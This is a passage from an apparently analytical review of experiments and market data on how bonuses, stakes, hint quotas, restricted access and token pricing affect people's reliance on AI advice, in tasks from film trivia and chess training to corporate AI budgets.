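Some people collected the bonus without doing independent work. In the flat-bonus group, participants chose to classify the picture themselves but then gave the AI's answer 45% of the time, compared with 32% in the targeted group and 17% in the group with no bonus. One participant said that even when the AI was right, "I would tend to solve the task myself in order to receive the bonus." Some of the matching answers were honest, because people who classify a picture themselves will often agree with an AI that is right.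 But copying could explain why accuracy didn't fall on the pictures that the AI classified better, even though people accepted far fewer of its answers. They may have kept relying on the AI by entering its answers themselves on the second screen.

The flat bonus was probably much too large. To set it, the researchers assumed that classifying a picture alone would take 20 seconds, and chose an amount that would make working alone on every picture as profitable as accepting every AI answer. Yet people with the flat bonus finished nearly 27 pictures in 300 seconds, or about one every 11 seconds. At that speed, the same calculation gives a bonus of about 0.6p instead of 3p. The right figure may be somewhat higher, because the 11-second average may include copied answers, which take less time than independent ones.

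### Stakes when the AI is usually wrong

An employer can avoid this problem by rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones, however people reach them, so that nobody gains by pretending to work alone. According to the theory, higher stakes should make people less willing to accept a less accurate AI just to save effort.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* describes five experiments in which researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small details in films, such as a character's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that led a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, to invent answers, so its advice was nearly always wrong.

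In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for saying "I don't know". Under this rule, answering is worthwhile only for someone more than 50% sure. Participants could request the AI's advice in Study 3 (843 people), while in Study 4 (853 people) it appeared automatically. The table shows how each group changed when money was at stake.

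| | Requests, out of six | "I don't know" | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 3, AI on request | 5.27 → 4.53 | 2% → 8% | 11% → 16% |
| Study 3, no AI | – | 32% → 41% | 28% → 27% |
| Study 4, AI shown automatically | – | 1% → 7% | 7% → 14% |
| Study 4, no AI | – | 35% → 39% | 27% → 27% |

Raising the stakes cut requests by 14% in Study 3. In Study 2, where the researchers explained the payments only once, requests fell from 5.44 to 4.93 and correct answers rose from 10% to 17%, but people said "I don't know" barely more often.

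People in Study 4 couldn't avoid the advice, and the researchers infer that the stakes made them override it more. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because it rests on the rise in correct answers and in "I don't know" responses. Two of the 18 prepared suggestions contained an acceptable answer (white for a football team's uniform and green for a turtle), but these can't explain the improvement because the researchers drew from the same suggestions with and without stakes. People without AI didn't get more answers right when money was at stake, which makes it less likely that people with AI improved just by looking up more answers elsewhere.

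Even with money at stake, most people who had the AI gave wrong answers. The averages in Study 3 imply that, under the payment rule, people with AI lost about 36 cents over the six questions, while people without it lost 3 cents. Someone who said "I don't know" every time would have lost nothing. People therefore over-relied on the AI in terms of accuracy and, unless they enjoyed guessing a good deal, in terms of overall benefit too.

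People with AI seem to have believed what it told them. In Study 2, people rated their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. Without stakes, confidence averaged 76 among people with AI and 30 among people without it, although those without AI were right almost three times as often. With stakes, the AI group's confidence was nearly the same, averaging 74.

The advice was almost always wrong, so anything that made people doubt it was likely to help. The experiments therefore can't show whether higher stakes make people better at spotting bad advice or just warier of all advice. Those who were just warier would do worse with an AI that was usually right.

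### When higher stakes increase reliance

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) found signs of the opposite effect. Participants diagnosed an invented disease in creatures made of blocks. A creature was ill if it had at least two of the listed symptoms. Participants judged 40 cases alone, then judged the same cases in a different order with an AI that was right on 28 of them. The analysis covered 52 people.

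Johnson told 24 participants that the disease was mild and promised them a £1.50 bonus that would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75% and disappear at 60%. The other 28 read that the disease was life-threatening, and their promised £4.50 bonus would shrink below 90% accuracy and disappear at 75%. (Everyone received £4.50 in the end.) Copying the AI every time would give 70% accuracy, enough to earn about £1 of the smaller bonus but none of the larger one. The high-stakes group therefore had good reason to try to do better than the AI.

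The high-stakes group took longer over its decisions but was no more accurate overall, and it made more mistakes on the cases the AI got wrong. Some of those mistakes would have happened without the AI, so a better measure is how often people kept a correct first diagnosis when the AI's was wrong. The typical person did so 42% of the time with low stakes and 33% with high stakes (p = 0.054).

People who took longer over a case were more likely to keep a correct diagnosis when the stakes were low, but the estimates imply that extra time made almost no difference when the stakes were high. But the groups were small, and because the money, the accuracy targets and the story about the disease all changed together, the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

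A much larger experiment also found that incentives increased reliance, but in this case the advice was good. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2024) had almost 1,500 people estimate prices for fixed pay, for pay that rose with accuracy, or in a tournament. Performance pay and tournament pay both led people to spend longer on the task and rely more on an algorithm's advice than fixed pay did.

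Participants estimated the nightly price of apartments in Vienna. Those with advice made their own estimate first, then saw the algorithm's and could revise. Performance pay raised the weight participants gave the advice by about 0.14 on the first apartment and 0.09 on later ones, while the tournament raised it by 0.05 to 0.07. Because the algorithm was far more accurate than the participants, giving its advice more weight reduced under-reliance, but the incentives did not significantly reduce the error in final estimates.

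*Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, an early abstract of the same work, contrasts the result with experiments from 1986 and 1990. In those experiments, financial incentives seemed to make people put in unproductive effort themselves instead of relying on a useful algorithm.

### What could reconcile the results

One explanation is that higher stakes make people less willing to take the easy option, and the easy option differed between experiments. In the film and picture experiments, accepting the AI's answer was easier than thinking. In the apartment experiment, people had already made an estimate, so keeping it was easier than weighing the algorithm's advice. If higher stakes make people work harder, they will follow the AI less in the film and picture experiments and more in the apartment experiment. This fits the theory, provided that the theory counts revising an answer as part of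 the effort of using the AI.

Johnson's result doesn't fit this explanation. Accepting the AI's diagnosis was easy, yet people seemed to do it more when the stakes were high. Johnson suggests the task was so hard that people couldn't check their own judgement, and under pressure they deferred to the AI, perhaps to share the responsibility. Suppose someone thinks they are right 75% of the time and the AI 70%. If pressure lowers their estimate of their own accuracy to 60%, the AI will seem the better choice, even though neither's actual accuracy has changed.

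A hard task doesn't always have this effect, since the film questions were hard too. But people usually know whether they have seen a film, whereas someone counting symptoms on an unfamiliar creature may have little idea whether the count is right. Holstein and colleagues cite research by Ho and others, which found that performance pay improves the quality of online workers' output only on tasks where extra effort helps. More time with a creature may not help someone who can't recognise its symptoms.

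Whether advice is optional seems to matter less. In Study 3, where people had to request advice, higher stakes increased the combined share of correct answers and "I don't know" responses by 12 percentage points. In Study 4, where everyone saw the advice, the increase was 13 points. The effects were similar even though people in Study 3 could avoid bad advice by not asking for it, while those in Study 4 had to reject an answer they had already read.

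Whether people can tell when the AI is wrong probably matters more. The picture experiment displayed the AI's confidence, and people were selective even without a bonus. The film experiments gave no such signal, and people trusted invented answers. Johnson's participants saw the correct diagnoses during practice, but in the later cases they had no sign of which AI diagnoses to doubt.

In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) argues that feedback and incentives can do more than technical explanations to help people judge when to rely on AI. In one experiment, by Dargnies and colleagues, managers overestimated their own ability to recruit staff and often refused to delegate hiring decisions to a better algorithm. They delegated more after receiving feedback on their own errors. Higher pay alone might not have had that effect, because managers who wrongly believe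 they are better judges than the algorithm would expect to earn more by ignoring it.

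## Quotas and restricted access in education

Schools rarely charge students for each question they ask an AI, and few teachers would want the students with the most money to get the most help. A teacher can instead set a quota, which gives everyone the same number of free requests. Each request a student uses then leaves one fewer for later, which matters more if they expect to need a lot of help.

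### What a free hint costs

Suppose a student has five hints for eight exercises that get steadily harder. Working alone, the student has a 95% chance of solving the first exercise, 85% for the second, and so on down to 25% for the eighth. A hint guarantees a solution, so it adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success on the first exercise and 75 on the last.

If the student has to decide in advance where to use the hints, the best plan is to save them for the last five exercises. Using one on the first exercise would mean going without one on the fourth, where it would add 35 points, or 0.35 of a solved exercise. A second early hint would have to come from the fifth exercise, where it would add 0.45. But a student who reaches the fourth exercise with all five hints has one for every exercise left, so using a hint no longer means going without one later.

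| When the student uses hints | Average hints used | Average exercises solved |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 4.80 |
| On the first five exercises | 5 | 6.05 |
| Only on the last two | 2 | 6.20 |
| On the last five | 5 | 7.55 |
| After trying an exercise and failing | 3.2 | 7.97 |

Trying each exercise first works best because the student uses hints only on those that turn out to be too hard. Five hints are then enough about 97% of the time, assuming that success on one exercise doesn't affect the chance of success on the next. The student usually finishes with unused hints, which aren't necessarily a sign of bad planning. But this approach takes more effort because the student has to attempt every exercise alone.

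A flat fee is the same on every exercise. Under a quota, students who expect to have hints left over lose nothing by asking, while those who have run out cannot ask at all. A quota also counts every request equally, so like a flat fee, it gives students a reason to ask for more help each time.

### A budget of 25 hints

Azimi (2026) tested a quota in *AI Literacy over Tool Design*, a seven-week pilot study on a master's course in data analysis. Azimi randomly assigned 16 students to an AI coach in their programming notebooks, while another 17 could use any AI tools they liked. The coach explained results and gave increasingly specific hints to students who were stuck, but didn't write code. Students could have up to 25 hints per session.

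They could also use the coach for no more than 15 minutes a session, and they had to write a short reflection at the end and label any code that came from AI. The study tested all these restrictions together, so it can't isolate the effect of the quota.

The two groups did equally well on their assignments and improved by similar amounts on a ten-question test of concepts, though students with the coach reported more confidence in their own competence. Because the groups were so small, Azimi ran no significance tests, and the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm from the package. Students with the coach also used ordinary AI tools at home, which would narrow any gap.

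Some students used most of their hints on the first problems and had few left for the harder ones. Others saved their hints and finished with most unused. Students who planned when to use hints scored higher on the assignments than those who saved them without a plan.

Planning hints may not be what raised these students' scores, because people who plan their hints may plan the rest of their work too. In both groups, students did better if they had made their own rules for using AI, such as writing a solution first and asking AI only to check it. Some students with hints left over may not have been hoarding them, since using all 25 within the 15-minute limit would have meant taking one every 36 seconds.

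The quota may have helped students form a useful habit. Students with the coach said that even at home, with ordinary AI tools, they would stop to consider whether a question was worth a hint. This habit could reduce unnecessary requests even where there is no limit, but the only evidence for it is students' own reports.

### Three prompts for an essay

In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026) set a much tighter limit. They asked 24 students to write at least 300 words on whether students should choose courses that interest them over courses likely to lead to jobs. Eight wrote alone, eight could send a chatbot up to three prompts, and eight could send as many as they liked.

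| | No AI | Up to three prompts | Unlimited prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prompts sent | – | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Average writing time | 22.5 minutes | 27.8 minutes | 30.4 minutes |
| Average grade | 88.7% | 88.4% | 89.4% |
| Would submit the essay as their own work | – | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

The grades were nearly the same, but with eight people per group the study could have detected only very large differences. More students in the three-prompt group said they would submit the essay as their own work, but the difference was three people and could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.3 on a standard test for small samples).

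The researchers also limited replies in the three-prompt group to about 100 words and told the chatbot to give general guidance, so the quota wasn't the only difference between the groups. Students with less text to copy would probably feel more ownership of their essays, however many prompts they had.

Among students limited to three prompts, 35% of prompts were for major revisions, while among those with unlimited prompts, 36% were for minor ones. Christenson and colleagues suggest that the limit made students concentrate on changes that mattered. The limit could also have made them ask for more in each prompt, as the theory predicts, since major revisions included requests to rewrite the whole essay. But the three-prompt group sent only about 20 prompts in total, so 35% is seven prompts.

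Mistakes also matter more under a tight quota. The chatbot had no memory of earlier messages, and some students sent follow-up questions that made no sense on their own. A student with three prompts used up a third of the quota with one such mistake.

### What unlimited help does to learning

The argument for rationing rests mainly on experiments in which people had free help and then lost it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* describes three of them, with 1,222 people in total. In the first, on fractions, people who had used a chatbot solved 57% of the final problems, while people who had worked alone solved 73%.

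That gap probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the chatbot could reach three by copying its answers. The analysis left out 41 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, though a few of them may have failed a separate attention check. It therefore compared nearly everyone who had AI with a group that had lost many of its weakest members.

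The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the chatbot appeared. Among the 585 people in the analysis, those who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those who hadn't. The gap was smaller but still statistically significant (p = 0.02). In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89% among 168 people.

People who had lost the chatbot also skipped more questions. In the first experiment, they skipped 20%, compared with 11% for people without AI. In the reading experiment, they skipped 8%, compared with 1%. In the second experiment, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Skipped questions counted as wrong, so part of the lower scores came from people not trying. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so people might try harder if the answers mattered to them. The test came straight after the chatbot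 disappeared, so the effect might fade after a few hours or days.

The kind of help people asked for may matter more than how often they asked. In the second experiment, 61% of people with the chatbot said they had used it mainly to get answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked mainly for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. The two groups had similar scores beforehand, but they chose how to use the chatbot, so the difference could reflect motivation. If the kind of help matters, a quota that counts hints and complete answers equally would not steer students towards hints.

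Evidence from longer periods is mixed. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, which used ten years of data from a maths-learning platform, found that generative AI reduced the time students spent on problems and how much they learned. But in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a randomised experiment with 211 undergraduates in two sessions about a week apart, access to AI improved learning, and a smaller gain remained after the researchers took the AI away. Students with AI spent as long on the task as the others, but they spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and looking for information.

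### The chess button

Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani followed chess players for 12 weeks in a 2025 study. Glessmer (2026) writes in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* that the 216 participants belonged to chess clubs and had at least a year of training. They earned $10 plus bonuses of up to $150.

In *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, two groups of players practised against a chess program on the same platform. The platform automatically alerted both groups to important positions where there was a best move to find, without revealing the move. After they moved, it told them whether they had found it. Players in one group could also press a button at any time to see the best move.

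Players with the button improved by 30% and those without it by 64%. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, written by one of the researchers, describes these figures as improvements in performance and says players with the button did worse when tested without AI. It doesn't give the scale, so the figures don't show how large the difference was in rating points or games. The gap remained in follow-up tests weeks later, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

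Players pressed the button about five times a game in the first week and 11 by the last. They also played 24% fewer training games than the other group, so they may have learned less partly because they practised less. Many said using the button made them feel they had accomplished less.

The theoretical case for charging people for lost skill depends on showing that they overlook the loss. These players knew about the loss and pressed the button anyway. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." When asked what training they would choose in future, 40% of the players with the button picked training with no tips. A price might help people like this stick to what they already want to do.

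Removing access to AI might help more than charging for it. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) models a junior researcher who has to make an effort to resist tempting quick rewards. AI can leave the researcher worse off even if they never use it, because resisting it takes effort. A price makes AI less tempting but still leaves it available. Removing AI isn't always better in the model, however, since AI can also lead the researcher to acquire more skill.

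### Whether a price would help

The chess study compared a free, unlimited help button with no button. Its results support letting the system decide when to help, which is different from charging for help. Removing the button has the same effect as setting a prohibitive price, but a moderate price might bring most of the benefit or none of it. Both groups learned more than club players who hadn't taken part, but no group was randomly assigned to go without alerts, so the study can't show how much the alerts themselves helped.

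Pressing the button did the most harm in positions that were difficult but within the player's ability, and little harm in very easy or very hard ones. A low price should mainly discourage requests in easy positions, where players gain least from help, so it would do little for learning. A higher price should also discourage the harmful requests, leaving mostly those in the hardest positions. Knowledge at Wharton recommends making students wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting requests per session, but the study tested neither.

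Experiments that penalized or charged for help during practice offer little evidence that doing so improves learning. Maier and colleagues' points penalty had no detectable effect on later test scores. In Wu and colleagues' fee experiment with logic puzzles, players' speed rose by 1.66 correct objects per minute at the higher fee, 1.32 at the lower fee and 1.95 without AI, but these differences are too uncertain to rank the three conditions.

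Better evidence supports changing the kind of help AI gives. Azimi describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand secondary-school students. An ordinary GPT-4 tutor helped students do better in practice but lowered their scores on a later exam without AI, while a version that gave hints instead of answers avoided that drop.

Students can also learn to ask better questions. *HelpCoach* (2026) tested a tool that coaches students on seeking help from AI while they solve problems. Coached and uncoached students gained similar amounts of knowledge at first, but only the coached students kept their gains.

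### When restricting access backfires

Restrictions can also reduce learning. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook. Some students had no AI, some had an AI tutor throughout, and the rest got the tutor after reading for ten minutes without it. Everyone then took a 25-question test without the book or the tutor and earned €0.25 for each correct answer.

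Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than students without AI. Those who had to wait for it scored only 0.13 higher, a gain that could be due to chance. The researchers had predicted that the delay would help, but the results suggest, though not conclusively, that it reduced scores (p = 0.066).

Students with immediate access to the tutor read for an average of 5.7 minutes before asking anything, rather than using it to avoid reading. They then asked more questions as they went on. Students who had to wait asked a burst of questions as soon as the tutor became available. Their prompts were longer than the other group's, and they sent about as many in total, 7.0 compared with 6.1. Fischer and colleagues suggest that their questions had built up while they waited.

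The conflicting results may be due to a difference between the chess button and this tutor. The button found good moves for the players, which was the skill they were practising. The tutor could explain the textbook, but the students still had to understand and remember it for the test. Restrictions may therefore do more good when the AI can do the practice for the learner, and more harm when it mainly explains. But the two studies also differed in length, subject and the kind of restriction, so this is only a plausible explanation.

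### Who runs out first

The same quota restricts weaker students more. Suppose a second student is 25 percentage points less likely to succeed on each of the eight exercises in the example. If this student asks only after failing, they need an average of 5.2 hints and run out about 41% of the time, compared with 3% for the first student. They also run out when they reach the hardest exercises.

Students who use up their quota may lose the help that benefits them most. In Fischer and colleagues' experiment, the gains from AI mostly went to students who had scored below average on an earlier test, though the researchers call this evidence only suggestive. Procrastinators seemed to benefit less. In the chess study, strong and weak players both overused the button, but this hurt the more motivated players less. A quota could therefore keep unmotivated students from asking for too much help, but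 leave weaker students who use help well without enough of it.

A teacher could give weaker students more hints, but then students would have a reason to appear weak. The teacher could instead allow one hint per exercise. Students then wouldn't have to plan ahead, but they couldn't save a hint from an easy exercise for a hard one.

### Turning to other chatbots

A quota applies only to the tool the teacher controls. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks*, Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026) gave 132 programming students one of four AI assistants that wouldn't provide complete solutions. Twenty of them (15%) said they had also used another chatbot. The share was 23% among students whose assistant could see their work but would only ask questions, and 9% to 15% in the other groups. This difference could be due to chance. Seventeen of the 20 said the assigned assistant hadn't given them adequate guidance.

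The true figure may be higher, because the researchers excluded students who never used the assigned assistant, including any who went straight to another one. None of these assistants had a quota, so the study doesn't show how many students would leave after running out of requests. Some of Azimi's students got around their limit by looking at the screens of classmates with unrestricted AI.

A quota discourages asking less when students can use another chatbot. Students won't go without help when they can get it elsewhere in seconds, and ChatGPT no longer limits everyday text messages for free users. Supervision makes this harder but doesn't prevent every breach. In Fischer and colleagues' laboratory, where staff watched the students and other websites were blocked, two participants still kept the tutor or the textbook open during the test. Outside a laboratory like this, a student who runs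 out of hints may switch to a chatbot that gives complete answers, which could harm their learning more than extra hints would have.

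## What price changes in real AI markets show

Most businesses that build AI into their own software pay by the token, so each fragment of text the model reads or writes adds to the bill. A flat subscription costs the same regardless of use, so an extra request feels free until the subscriber reaches a usage limit.

The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) reported using about $1,000 worth of tokens a month from both Anthropic and OpenAI, each on a subscription that cost $100. Customers don't always know which kind of plan they have. *Building AI-Intensive Software with AI* (2026) describes a team that thought it was paying for a coding agent by the token when it had a flat subscription. The team warns that trying to save tokens on such a plan is wasted effort.

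### Different prices for the same model

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated how buyers respond to token prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models. Simply comparing cheap models with expensive ones would be misleading, because better models tend to cost more and also attract more use. The researchers therefore used open-source models, which any company with enough computing power can run and sell. Several companies often sell the same model at different prices. (The researchers also had data from Microsoft's Azure service, but didn't use it for these estimates.)

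They related the logarithm of the tokens each company sold per day to the logarithm of its price, so the slope is the price elasticity. They also adjusted for the service's speed and how much text it could handle at once. The 95% intervals in the table are calculated from the published standard errors.

| What the comparison holds constant | Price elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The date | −0.55 | −0.73 to −0.37 |
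| The date and the model | −1.08 | −1.45 to −0.71 |
| The model on each date, and each seller's usual sales of it | −1.11 | −1.54 to −0.68 |

The last estimate is the most credible because it compares sellers of the same model on the same day. It implies that a seller that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens and earns about 1% more revenue. Given the interval, its revenue could also fall.

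The estimate is close to the rough figure of −1.2 from the logic puzzles, but the two measure different choices. A puzzle player who refused to pay had to think for themselves, whereas an OpenRouter customer could buy the same model from another seller. Sometimes OpenRouter's software chose the seller for the customer, partly based on price.

Demand for AI as a whole should respond less to price than this, since a buyer who changes sellers doesn't use less AI. Demirer and colleagues therefore doubt that, in the short run, lower prices will increase AI use enough to raise total spending, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. Over several years, however, firms may find new uses for cheaper AI, which day-to-day price differences can't reveal.

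### A summer sale on OpenRouter

A 2026 sale came closer to an experiment. From July 27 to August 14, OpenRouter's customers got 50% off two new OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, while a third, Sol, stayed at full price. During the sale, OpenAI also cut its list prices by 20% for Terra and 80% for Luna, as it announced in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). In August, OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compared daily use during the sale with use in the weeks before.

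| | Terra | Luna | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price for most of the sale, compared with before | 40% | 10% | 100% |
| Daily tokens, compared with before | 5.6 times | 13.8 times | 1.1 times |
| Customers' spending, compared with before | 2.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| Price elasticity | −1.9 | −1.1 | – |

The last two rows are rough calculations that leave out the first three days of the sale, before the list prices fell. Luna's use rose far more than Terra's, but its discount was also far larger. Terra's customers responded more for each percentage change in price.

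All three models had been available for less than three weeks when the discounts began, and use of a popular new model may grow quickly at any price. Sol's use grew by only 11%, which suggests that newness explains little of the increase for the other two. But Sol is an imperfect comparison because some of its customers may have switched to the discounted models, which would make the discounts look more effective than they were. OpenAI also made Sol faster on the day it cut the other models' list prices, which would make the discounts look less effective than they were.

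When the sale ended, the prices of Terra and Luna on OpenRouter doubled, although OpenAI kept its list-price cuts. More than 100,000 customers had used the two models during the sale. About 32% of them used either model in the next six days, and 18% used them at least as heavily as before. Yet average daily use was 38% higher than during the sale, which OpenRouter attributed mostly to a few very large customers.

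Most customers therefore stopped, at least for a while, but the total number of tokens didn't fall. A few companies starting large projects could have caused the increase even if the higher price deterred many others. Six days is also too short to judge who had left for good, because someone who uses a model every two weeks could easily be counted as lost.

### Switching models or using more AI

Terra and Luna together grew from 0.7% to 7.8% of all tokens on OpenRouter, and the company calculates that about three quarters of this gain came from other AI labs. Shares add up to 100%, so the other labs would have lost share even if all their customers had stayed and used as much as before. The calculation therefore doesn't show that three quarters of the new use came from people switching.

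OpenRouter also says that OpenAI's daily tokens nearly doubled while its share rose from 7.1% to 12.4%, which means total use of the marketplace must have grown by about a tenth. This growth explains how the other labs could lose share even though, as OpenRouter reports, use of their models rose slightly. Much of the extra use of Terra and Luna was therefore probably new to OpenRouter. It may not have been new use of AI, because developers who had been buying directly from OpenAI could get the discount by moving to OpenRouter. The other labs might also have grown more without the sale.

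Demirer and colleagues found evidence of both switching and new use in the weeks around earlier launches. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of the previous version fell by almost as much as use of the new one rose. But when xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model that was free in one popular app, it gained a huge share within a week without any visible drop in use of its main rivals. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, reports that people found many more tasks for models that became very cheap, but it describes overall demand as inelastic, meaning that use changes by a smaller percentage than price.

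A price rise doesn't reduce over-reliance if people respond by switching to a cheaper model, because they still depend on AI as much as before. If the cheaper model is less accurate and they accept its answers just as readily, they will accept more wrong ones.

### What businesses spend

Ramp, a company that handles business spending, tracks what US firms on its platform pay for AI. According to its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), the average price they paid for a million tokens fell 41% between March and September, from $1.15 to $0.68. Firms used more tokens, mainly on relatively cheap models. The share going to the most advanced models fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45%.

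In *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026), Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes the 41% fall to both lower prices and customers moving to cheaper models. A firm that moves half its tokens from a $2 model to a 50-cent one lowers its average price from $2 to $1.25, even if neither model's price changes. Dividing the growth in tokens by the 41% fall therefore wouldn't give a price elasticity.

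Among the 1% of firms that spend most on AI per employee, monthly spending fell 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205 per employee. Ramp warns that many engineers take holidays in August and that the estimate may change. It had raised July's figure by about $600 when more transactions came in. If it raised August's by the same amount, the fall would shrink by about three quarters.

These firms are also very unusual. The median firm in Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* spent $11.38 per employee per month, about the price of one subscription seat. Total spending therefore mostly reflects a few heavy users, and changes in token prices may not affect what an employee with a flat subscription pays for another request.

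### Moving from flat fees to charges by use

GitHub Copilot used to count each request the same, but it switched to token-based credits in June 2026, so developers could no longer ignore the price differences between models. According to TechSpot, a million tokens of output cost about $1.25 on a small OpenAI model and $30 on an advanced one. People who use up their allowance now have to buy more credits or stop, whereas before they could continue with a cheaper model.

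Many users posted their figures on social media and forums, and Ars Technica (2026) reported that some had used up a month's credits in less than a day. People with high bills are the most likely to post about them, and the posts don't show what these users did next.

Total use kept growing. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reported in October that credit use from GitHub's agentic features, which carry out longer tasks on their own, had more than doubled. Charging by use may not have caused this growth, because GitHub also gave existing business customers extra credits from June to August and had said it would loosen its usage limits once the new billing began. Subscribers with annual plans who stayed on the old billing could serve as a rough comparison, but they don't use credits and the reported figure counts only credits, so it can't separate the effect of the price from these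 other changes.

Some sellers charge only for results. Intercom charges for each conversation that its customer-service agent, Fin, resolves, according to *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (2026). A failed request costs nothing, as with the refund in Wu and colleagues' earlier puzzle experiment, so customers have less reason to hold back requests that might fail. Paying for finished work also encourages them to hand over a whole task rather than ask for a hint.

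### When the employer pays

At work, the person who asks AI for help usually doesn't pay for it. In Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (2026), a consultant said one client had spent half a billion dollars in a month after failing to limit employees' use of Claude. Many employers have responded with rules instead of passing the price on to employees. Amazon, Walmart, Cisco, Uber and Meta have capped use, discouraged waste or pushed staff towards cheaper models, according to the Financial Times' *'We created a monster'*.

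The bank Citi switched off three advanced models on June 24, soon after its supplier began charging by use. Nolan (2026), in *Major Companies Throttle Employee AI Access as Costs Exceed Budgets*, summarises a leaked email that attributed most of the increase in consumption to those models. Citi had earlier asked staff to choose weaker models where possible and reminded them that they all drew on the same pool of credits. A shared pool gives each person little reason to economise, because colleagues bear nearly all the cost of an extra request.

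Uber instead limited each employee to $1,500 a month on each AI coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). Willison calculated that someone with his habits would have about $500 left on each tool. The limit gives that person no reason to ask less, as with a student who expects to have hints left over.

Accenture's approach is closer to a price. It pays for $29 of Claude use per person per month from a central budget, while some employees had been using up to $1,000 worth (Cox, 2026, *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude*). Use above $29 needs approval and comes out of a project's budget, though Accenture denies that this is a firm limit (Waterschoot, 2026, *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*). Employees still don't spend their own money, but they have to persuade someone that the extra help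 is worth paying for.

### Why tokens can't measure over-reliance

One request to a coding agent to fix a program may use more tokens than a hundred quick questions. If a person's token use later halves, they may be asking for less help, writing clearer instructions or using a more efficient agent. Employers can also encourage unnecessary use. According to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon had a leaderboard of employees' AI use until it scrapped it in 2026. A ranking like that rewards token use whether or not it helps with the work.

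Much of the use on OpenRouter doesn't come directly from a person asking for help. Its main customers are developers who build apps, and their software can send requests automatically. People who use those apps may never see the token price. If the developer switches to a cheaper model, the bill changes even though the user has made no new decision.

Even a complete record of one person's requests and payments would not show how well they would have done alone. Suppose a Citi programmer stops asking an advanced model to check code. The bank's bill would fall by the same amount whether or not they found the same errors themselves. If they did, they have avoided unnecessary help, but if they missed an error that the model would have caught, the restriction has created under-reliance.
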